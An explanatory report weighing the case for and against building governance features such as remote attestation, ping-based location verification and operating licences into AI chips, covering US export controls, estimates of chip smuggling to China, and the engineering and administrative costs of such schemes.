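# The case for and against building governance into AI chips

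## What does it mean to build governance into AI chips?

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. A governance feature helps someone check or enforce a rule on the chip's use, and can be built into the chip itself, its firmware or attached hardware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The maker normally signs it cryptographically so that the chip can reject altered versions. Much of the research literature uses the terms "hardware-enabled mechanism" or "on-chip mechanism" for these features. They range from the mildest, which lets an owner show which firmware a chip runs, to the harshest, which stops the chip when a licence lapses.

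### Why chips

Building a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them and send them abroad at almost no cost. Computing power, however, depends on hardware, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call "a physical and excludable resource". A chip can be in only one place at a time, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. AI chips are also expensive, and developers of the most advanced models need a great many, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s, which an inspector can count. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end data-centre AI chips, so a rule on them need not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

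Few firms make AI chips. Nvidia dominates design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also a Washington think tank, concludes from this concentration that every cutting-edge AI chip could carry the same governance features if a small number of allied countries agreed. Design has since become somewhat less concentrated. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects. Manufacturing therefore supports the argument better than design does.

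### The rules that already exist

US export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on licence applications and keeps the Entity List, a blacklist that exporters check their customers against. It also looks for diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user its export terms forbid. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's research centre CSET explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that BIS relies for this on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign sites. Sweeping controls on AI chips for China began in October 2022, and BIS has widened them unevenly since. Some sales are still allowed. Lawfare describes a 2026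 rule that permits conditional sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, up to half of each chip's US sales. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered users. It also covers chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could previously get remote access to chips they were barred from buying.

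All of this acts on sales, shipments and services, whereas governance features would act on the chip itself after the sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that in October 2023 BIS asked for technical ways to limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested that chips with such limits might be exempt from some controls.

### Remote attestation: a chip that proves facts about itself

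Remote attestation is the least intrusive of the main proposals. A chip sends a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs, and someone elsewhere checks the statement. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the checker tests the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

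Nvidia already sells chips whose firmware can be checked remotely, a process called attestation. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates to May 2026, is free to customers who run its data-centre chips. A small program on the customer's server collects measurements that the chip has signed. Nvidia compares them with reference values it produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. The service also monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The customer installs the program and reads the result, whereas a governance version would send the result to a regulator, or to a foreign government under a treaty.

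Such a version could also cover more than firmware. Many AI chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter unnoticed. A meter inside it could let the chip sign a statement of how much computation a training run used, without the developer having to hand over the model or the data. This is harder than checking firmware because a signed total covers only the chips that report. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could spread a job over several data centres or leave some machines out.

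### Location verification: a chip whose whereabouts someone can check

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip. Its signals do not easily reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that figure and favours timing a message instead, a method usually called ping-based verification.

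1. The maker gives each chip a secret key of its own and stores it where the owner cannot read it.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number over the internet and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives. It checks the signature, to make sure that this chip answered and no other machine.
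5. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies the result by the speed of the signal. That gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be, and so a circle on the map.
6. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds for each direction. Light in a vacuum travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometres away. In glass fibre, which carries most internet traffic, light travels only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres. The chip is normally much closer than either figure, because equipment along the way adds time and internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich,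 Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 kilometres when the direct distance is about 7,500.

Anyone who holds the chip can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. Delay therefore enlarges the circle of possible locations, which can make the chip look farther away but never nearer than it is. A smuggler with a chip in Shanghai gains little from this if the regulator checks whether the reply rules out a forbidden country, because a slow reply rules out nothing. IAPS suggests a hard time limit, beyond which a chip counts as unverified.

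Some schemes estimate the chip's most likely position instead of setting an outer limit on where it could be, and these are easier to fool. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which selective delays shifted such an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed.

IAPS gives an example with a landmark server in Osaka. The one-way signal time for a chip in Tokyo is 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of signals in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. For a chip that a buyer has secretly resold to Shanghai, the time is 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. The regulator cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

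The result of the test can depend on which signal speed it assumes. A radio or laser link can in principle outrun fibre, so a determined cheat might beat the fibre limit, but nobody can beat the vacuum limit. Under that stricter assumption, however, the honest chip in Tokyo could be as far as 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. A circle of that radius includes part of north-eastern China, so the honest owner would fail the test. Based on trials with real ping times, IAPS expects such failures perhaps more than half the time, unless engineers calibrate the system better. Landmarks closer to the chips would help, and IAPS thinks several dozen at most would be enough for the whole world.

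The timing is also useless if the signature is false. Someone who extracts the key could answer from a different machine near the landmark. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to fix this weakness by recognising the hardware itself.

Nvidia has also built a program that customers can install to estimate a chip's rough location from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed. It was to be available first on Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to turn it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, so a smuggler can leave it off.

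### Operating licences: a chip that needs permission to run

Unlike attestation and location checks, which produce information, an operating licence gives its issuer power over the chip. The licence is a renewable digital key without which the chip stops working or slows down. CNAS likens it to the product licence that unlocks paid software. The issuer could be the manufacturer or a regulator.

In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence allows a fixed amount of work. A meter in the chip counts the work, for instance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or shuts down until the operator loads a new licence. Most of the remaining design is meant to prevent forgery and reuse. The issuer signs every licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. Each licence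 names the one chip it works on. It also carries a number that rises with each renewal, so the chip can reject an old licence if it is loaded again.

An issuer can disable a smuggled chip by refusing its next renewal, without sending it a command. A regulator could also combine these functions by making renewal depend on a successful location check or on the owner's consent to attestation.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use. Customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. It is much milder than the proposals for AI chips because it controls particular functions, not whether the processor runs at all.

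### Where the feature sits, and who can tamper with it

The same governance function can be built into a chip's circuits, its firmware, or separate hardware. A feature in the circuits is hard for the owner to remove, but it reaches only future chips, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a significant design change could take several years to get into production. Firmware is quicker because a manufacturer can update chips it has already sold, reaching at least some of the installed base (all AI chips in use at a given time). IAPS thinks location checks could be added this way, because existing Nvidia and AMD chips have security modules that could probably handle the keys and signatures. But firmware is limited by the chip's hardware, so an update can't add a safe place to store a key if the chip lacks one. Separate hardware could be a network switch that limits how many chips work together,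 or a sealed enclosure around a server.

Wherever the feature sits, the person with the most reason to attack it may own the building it is in. Engineers distinguish between tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone interfered, like the seal on a medicine bottle, but does not stop them. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent interference, which O'Gara and colleagues define as putting it beyond the skill and budget of any relevant attacker. Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector checks the hardware, and CNAS considers it a feasible next step where occasional inspections are possible, with tamper-proofing as a longer-term aim. Another worry is that a single successful attack could defeat every chip of the same design, which is known as a class break.

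Much of the underlying technology is in everyday use. Protected hardware in the iPhone blocks apps that Apple has not authorised. Google remotely checks that the chips in its own data centres have not been compromised, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to detect cheating. These are weaker precedents than they look, because Google has no reason to falsify reports from its own machines, as a smuggler would. CNAS also says that commercial versions do not typically have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

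### The parties

The main supporters in Congress are the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, is a cosponsor. Outside Congress, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, backs the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. CNAS and IAPS have published designs and urged chipmakers to develop them. Nvidia and its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, are on the other side. The association came out against the bill in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). BIS, which enforces the existing controls, and the cloud companies and AI developers that buy the chips also have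 a stake.

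## What could rules on the chip do that export bans cannot?

In January 2024 two US research organisations, CNAS and RAND, made much the same case for governance features on chips. They argued that bans by country and chip performance shut out many harmless buyers, and that smugglers get round them anyway. A chip that could report on itself, or stop itself from running, would let a regulator target particular users and uses. American firms could then sell more chips at less risk. The evidence of large-scale smuggling is much stronger than the evidence that a chip could restrict its own use.

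### Bans by country and performance

An official deciding on an export licence knows roughly where a chip is going and how fast it is, but can't tell much from that about what the buyer will do with it.

The performance limits in export rules also change. Under the January 2026 rule that opened some sales to China, BIS (2026) considers a chip case by case if its total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fit. Before that rule, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, including sales of the same H200, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology.

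Lists of restricted countries tend to grow because buyers can resell chips. The US government worries mainly about users in China and a handful of other countries, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but it restricts several more because it fears that chips sold there will reach those users. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, writes in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the controls covered China and a few arms-embargoed countries in 2022, and that by 2025 some form of restriction applied to all but 18 countries. The Trump administration was working to replace that scheme in May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). CNAS expects such broad controls to hurt American chip firms, annoy partner countries and encourage foreign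 manufacturers to design products without American parts.

Some existing export rules already concern users and uses, so calling them "blunt" is a little unfair. The Entity List names particular companies. Americans who help to train AI models may also need a licence if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company based in an arms-embargoed country. BIS can already write precise rules, but it has far more trouble checking compliance after delivery, which is mainly what a governance feature would improve. Burga told AI Frontiers that the agency had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

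### How much smugglers get through

Smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country to import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. According to Burga, setting up a shell company can take a few hours and cost a few thousand dollars.

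American prosecutors disagree with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars.

The most detailed public estimate of total chip smuggling to China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, which allows two separate estimates of the total.

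For the diversion estimate, Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted the total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market, which it put at between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one handles in a year. It then raised the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, since it thinks only about 82 percent of the chips pass through middlemen. For each method, a simulation repeatedly drew values for the uncertain quantities to produce a range of totals.

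| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: chips leaving legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale: chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's.

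The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be a quarter larger than the known one if investigators have found 80 percent of the diverted chips, and ten times as large if they have found 10 percent.

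The known cases also total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, people at the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion in chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press reports say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

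Earlier estimates are similar. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its resale estimate. Still, even the low end of Epoch's range is 290,000. It is safe to say that smugglers evade the controls on a large scale, but any specific figure is much less certain.

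### What a location check would catch

Epoch counts only chips physically moved into China, the kind of diversion that location checks target. In the Supermicro case, according to the indictment, the smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers that carried the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests requesting a cryptographic signature from a powered-on chip to confirm that it matches its sticker. A replica could not provide the signature because it has no key. The real chips, by then in China, could have responded only too slowly to pass a location check, or not at all.

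Smugglers can easily take chips offline, so smuggled chips would probably usually stop responding. Burga thinks this would still be useful, because BIS could focus only on those chips. But BIS would not know where they had gone, so it would still have to send someone to look, and it is short of staff.

Several kinds of diversion would escape the check, at least for a time:

- A chip cannot answer while it sits in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method shows little between export and installation, which is when many chips disappear. A rule could narrow this gap by requiring every chip to register at its declared site within a set time.
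- The chips already in China are probably lost to the check. A firmware update could in principle add it to older models, and researchers have shown a rudimentary version working on H100s, but a smuggler has no reason to install the update. By Epoch's estimate, H100s and H200s made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024. Newer Blackwell chips, on which Nvidia plans to introduce its own location software, made up only about half of the 2025 total.
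- A Chinese company can rent chips that never enter China. Epoch leaves this out of its estimate because US rules generally permitted it at the time. The November 2026 rule now restricts some of it, but the chip's location would be just as lawful as before.

A location check also cannot show who owns the company that bought a chip. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. The US government has not accused either firm of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes, and some of the chips were leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. For a chip in California, a location check would only confirm that it was there. The check could help if someone later moved one of the resold chips to China.

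Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks as highly effective, by which they mean hard to evade even for well-funded groups with links to a state. The rating is their own judgement, and no test supports it. They also describe ways to cheat, such as using very fast private connections to make a chip look closer to a server than it is. But the rating seems about right for ordinary commercial smuggling, since a broker who relabels servers is unlikely to have the means to forge thousands of timed signatures.

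### From reporting to refusing

Location checks can enforce export rules only about where a chip is. To also control who uses it and for what, CNAS and RAND propose chips that can disable themselves.

RAND's paper, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, covers two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes both. The first, "offline licensing", is another name for an operating licence. The second, a "fixed set", restricts a chip's network connections so that the buyer cannot combine it with many others into a large cluster. A university could then buy a few dozen chips for research, but a middleman who bought the chips of a hundred universities could not build a supercomputer from them.

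CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. A software update could apply changes in the export rules to the chips.

BIS can currently prosecute a smuggler or refuse the next sale, but it cannot do anything to a chip that has already been delivered. The module would let BIS act on that chip through its operating licence, even if the agency discovered the smuggling a year after delivery.

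However, the chip could not make that discovery. It can prove which chip it is, but not who owns the company that bought it or who is renting it. CNAS accepts that its scheme would need a way to track ownership. Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners, but they warn that such searches can miss well-disguised ones. Control over users would therefore still depend on ordinary investigative work, and the chip would enforce the decisions that followed. If BIS decided that one of the Chinese-owned firms in California should not have its chips, it could use an operating licence to switch them off.

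### Export access as a reward

Chipmakers would have to design and build these mechanisms, and CNAS proposes to reward them with market access. It calls the idea "advance export market commitments", after contracts in which governments promise to buy a vaccine if someone succeeds in developing it. The Commerce Department would publish a set of security features, and firms that built them into their controlled chips would receive certain concessions. For example, the government might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or drop its presumption of refusal for lower-risk customers in China. Because export restrictions cost chip firms so much revenue, CNAS thinks such promises could lead them to do the research without public spending.

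RAND's paper has a similar aim, stated in its subtitle, of finding technical ways to exempt products from entries 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list. Those entries cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A chip with the right features would be exempt from those controls.

Burga sets out a more cautious scheme on rebuilding.tech. Under the rules in force in 2025, firms in many countries could each receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would cut that limit to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. No firm could receive more chips without a licence than before, so if the features turned out to be easy to defeat, the controls would be no weaker than they were in 2025.

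This has some precedent. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the big American cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard. BIS has also made one type of authorisation for foreign data centres depend on proof that the chips have stayed in the country, and named timing-based location checks as an acceptable method.

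The two schemes differ most over China. CNAS would consider easing sales to low-risk Chinese customers after testing in less hostile places. Burga would not send even certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any safeguard. The claim that rules on the chip allow more sales at less risk is much easier to defend for Malaysia or Poland, where the worry is resale, than for China, where the buyer's own government may want to remove the safeguard. But China is the market chipmakers most want back, so a scheme that excludes it is safer but offers them less.

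The reward also loses value if the government opens a market for other reasons, as it partly did with the H200 decision of January 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had warned Transformer that location verification makes sense only if Washington still wants to restrict China's access to chips. The rule of November 2026 suggests that it does, at least for now. Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that every chip of comparable power must also have the feature, because otherwise a buyer who wants to avoid it will get the computing power from another source.

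### Starting from the threat

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, criticizes the wider enthusiasm for these mechanisms. Heim advises starting with a particular threat, working out what assurance would counter it, and only then choosing a mechanism. Starting with a chip feature and then looking for uses can easily produce something that counters no particular threat. Heim adds that no chip can distinguish good AI from bad, and that software may sometimes do the same job as new hardware.

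Suppose a Chinese developer plans to train a large model on 10,000 smuggled chips that a distributor in Malaysia bought legally. BIS needs to learn that the chips have left Malaysia soon enough to stop the next shipment. It doesn't need to know anything about the model. A signed location check can give BIS this information in time if the chips must respond by a set date after delivery and someone visits the site when a batch doesn't respond.

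How often the check has to run depends on how quickly chips can be smuggled. Prosecutors say that Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Burga's draft rule gives monthly checks as an example, but at that pace a large part of such a shipment could reach China before a check detected it. Weekly checks would add little burden, since each one is only a short exchange of messages.

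A location check only reports where a chip is, so it could not assure BIS that smuggled chips would be useless in China. For that stronger assurance, BIS would need an operating licence, and hardware tough enough to protect the licence from people who have the chip in their own laboratory. This is a much bigger engineering job, and a regulator should decide whether it needs the stronger assurance before asking chipmakers to do it.

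In the weaker version, the hardware has to protect the chip's secret key, but the rest can be firmware, which Rohlf considers far cheaper and more flexible than new circuits, though easier for a state to search for flaws. An optional program like Nvidia's would not be enough. If the developer rents the 10,000 chips from a cloud company, no new feature may be necessary. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim says that a cloud provider typically can't see what its customers are computing, but knows how many chips they use and for how many hours, because it bills them on that basis. Heim thinks this information is already very useful, and it would be enough to notice a very large training run, provided that the cloud company is honest.

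None of the proposed mechanisms can ensure that chips will not carry out harmful requests. Suppose someone downloads an ordinary AI model and uses it to help design a dangerous DNA sequence. If the chip is in a permitted country and its owner has a valid licence, location and licence checks would not stop the job. A meter might not show anything unusual either, because the job may be small. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional computing power, so people could get enough at home or through smuggling. A chip also does the same kind of arithmetic whether its user is researching a vaccine or a poison. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes a similar point about data centre inspectors, who would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

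*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) presents hardware features partly as a way to avoid intrusive surveillance, such as reading every request.

Supporters have proposed ways for chips to help enforce some rules about end use. Some researchers want programmable devices that would refuse disallowed functions, and CNAS suggests that a chip could help prove which data went into a training run. Both ideas could work where a rule concerns something measurable, such as the amount of computation, the size of the cluster or the presence of biological data. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained on biological sequence data with more than a certain amount of computation. Such rules cover "end use" only in a narrow sense, because they mostly concern how developers train large models, not what people later do with them.

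A chip could also use remote attestation to prove that it was running a model together with an approved filter for dangerous requests. The software filter, not the chip, would identify those requests. Anyone could avoid the filter by running a small enough model on a gaming card, since CNAS would put its mechanisms primarily on data-centre chips.

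## What would the features cost to design, build and run?

A location check that runs in firmware would probably cost less than $100 per chip, and possibly about a dollar, for a chip that sells for about $25,000. Hardware that can resist tampering by the chip's owner would take years to develop, and nobody has published a price for it. Supporters of a mandate usually cite the cost of the firmware check, while many of the industry's objections apply mainly to the tamper-resistant hardware. Both would take up engineers' time and chip area, slow the chip, require servers and staff to run the scheme, and create extra work for customers.

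### Engineering time

A location check needs little new engineering because the chip already has most of the parts. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the firmware update would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a full rollout could take as little as six months, about the 180 days the Chip Security Act allowed when introduced. A firmware update doesn't require a major change in chip architecture, which takes two to three years and was critics' reason for calling that deadline unrealistic.

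According to IAPS, the remaining design work includes writing the program that communicates with the landmark servers and deciding how chip and server verify each other's identities. A chip that shut itself down after too long without a successful check would also need its own reliable clock, which is harder to secure.

Hardened hardware is a much bigger job. CNAS thinks that chipmakers could add the missing functions with moderate effort, but that protecting them from tampering would be hard. In January 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop that protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the same CNAS work allows another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. On those figures, a project that began in January 2027 would have its full effect between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

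O'Gara and colleagues explain why protection is slow to develop. Much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving a way in for an attacker's tools. Engineers have not tested existing protections extensively on such chips, and outside researchers may struggle to do so without the chipmakers' help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers could start with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure.

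The cost may also recur, because chip designs change, more companies now make their own chips, and AI developers connect their chips in different ways. A mechanism that fits Nvidia's current products too closely would need expensive rework for other companies' chips.

Ansari reviewed the published research and sorted 20 governance mechanisms by how ready they are. Some appear in two groups because one version is easier than another. Eight of the 20 have a version that is deployable now, but none of the eight is a new feature in a chip. They are:

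- cloud companies' billing records
- software that recognises AI training from its pattern of computer use
- monitoring of electricity use
- analysis of trade data
- physical inspection
- cloud companies' power to refuse customers
- ordinary export controls
- legal duties to report large training runs

Ansari classes software location checks and attestation that uses existing commercial hardware as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. On-chip meters, off-switches and attestation that could withstand a hostile state still need research and development. Ansari calls versions of three mechanisms speculative: a limit, built into the chip, on how many chips can work together; a requirement that several parties sign cryptographically before a training run can start; and remote disablement. Ansari's doubt about remote disablement is political, because countries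 that import chips may refuse to let a foreign government switch off their chips.

RAND held a workshop of 13 experts in April 2024 and wrote it up in June 2025. Some participants judged narrow features more feasible and broad ones riskier, which fits Ansari's ratings, though the group was small.

### Chip area and speed

A firmware location check takes up no extra space on the chip. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety says the check would run separately from the customer's computations, much as temperature monitoring does.

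Ansari describes Petrie's design for on-chip metering, which scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent more area. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit, because each block would also need protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. If that protection doubled the size of every block, the extra area would still be only about 1 percent.

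Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and passes all the chip's data through it. One enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of exposed blocks. But Ansari found no published work on how much the extra step would slow the chip down. Buyers of AI chips are paying for speed, so the size of that slowdown may be the most important number missing from the debate.

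The cheapest way to build a meter would be to reuse the performance counters already in H100s. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this option the weakest against a hostile owner.

Security parts are not expensive in themselves. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* is sceptical of broad "trusted chip" policies and warns that security features raise costs, but it notes that consumers can buy add-on hardware security for less than $30. Those consumer parts, however, do not have to keep a government laboratory out of a hot, heavily wired server.

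### Servers and staff

IAPS estimates that a software-only location check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its very tentative figures for each landmark server are $1,500 to $3,000 for set-up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that. IAPS has several dozen servers in mind, and fifty would cost between $575,000 and about $1.8 million over five years, so the total would stay under $1 million only if costs were near the low end of those ranges. The server figures also leave out the salaries of the people who write the firmware.

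Transformer reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates seem to describe different services. Several dozen servers are meant to show only that a chip is outside a forbidden country, whereas the larger network would have servers near the world's major data centres. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, the right solution depends on how precise the location has to be and on the power, performance and cost required. The Center for AI Safety says that the check can place a chip within about 50 miles. That is more precise than an anti-smuggling check needs, and the lower estimate may not cover it.

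Renting could reduce either bill. Researchers who demonstrated the method on H100s used Google's cloud servers, according to Transformer.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would also need ten more full-time employees to run the scheme, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. If 1 percent of a million chips failed a location check, those ten people would have 10,000 chips to ask about, though many would be in the same few buildings. Following up on the results could easily be more work for a small agency than collecting them.

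The Congressional Budget Office also found that the bill would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a cost as significant. This estimate is a poor guide to what chipmakers would spend, because it leaves out the cost of meeting new conditions on export licences. Exporters have no right to a licence, so the law does not count those conditions as a "mandate". The estimate covers only companies that need no licence but would have to give the Commerce Department information on request.

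### The burden on customers

Most customers would hardly notice a location check, but chips in "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, cannot answer a landmark server. Trade associations raised this problem in a letter to Congress in July 2025. Many leading AI developers are trying to adopt air-gapping as a defence against theft, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so the rule could cause the most difficulty for some of the most security-conscious customers.

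A version of the bill from that month, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gives these sites other ways to comply. Auditors could visit and count the chips, or a company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still had secure control of them. So an American cloud company could certify its own offline site in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company would probably have to let auditors in, unless the Commerce Department approved some other method. Neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents have published a cost per audit.

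An operating licence could work offline, because the chip checks the signature itself and staff could carry the file in by hand. The inconvenience would depend on how long each licence lasted. Each licence is valid for only one chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips with monthly renewals would need 1.2 million licences a year. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing on this scale as an open research question.

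Sealed enclosures would be the heaviest burden. They could stop a data centre's technicians from reaching a faulty chip to repair it, and they could raise false alarms. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day, and each might interrupt a training run. Some of the responses that O'Gara and colleagues discuss would permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing fuses inside it. If every false alarm did that, the owner would lose a tenth of the cluster each year. Customers would have good reason to refuse such a product until its maker had shown that false alarms were far rarer.

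### The objection that nobody has tested it

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that Congress should not require mechanisms that nobody has tried at scale. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). The trade associations' letter had asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards first.

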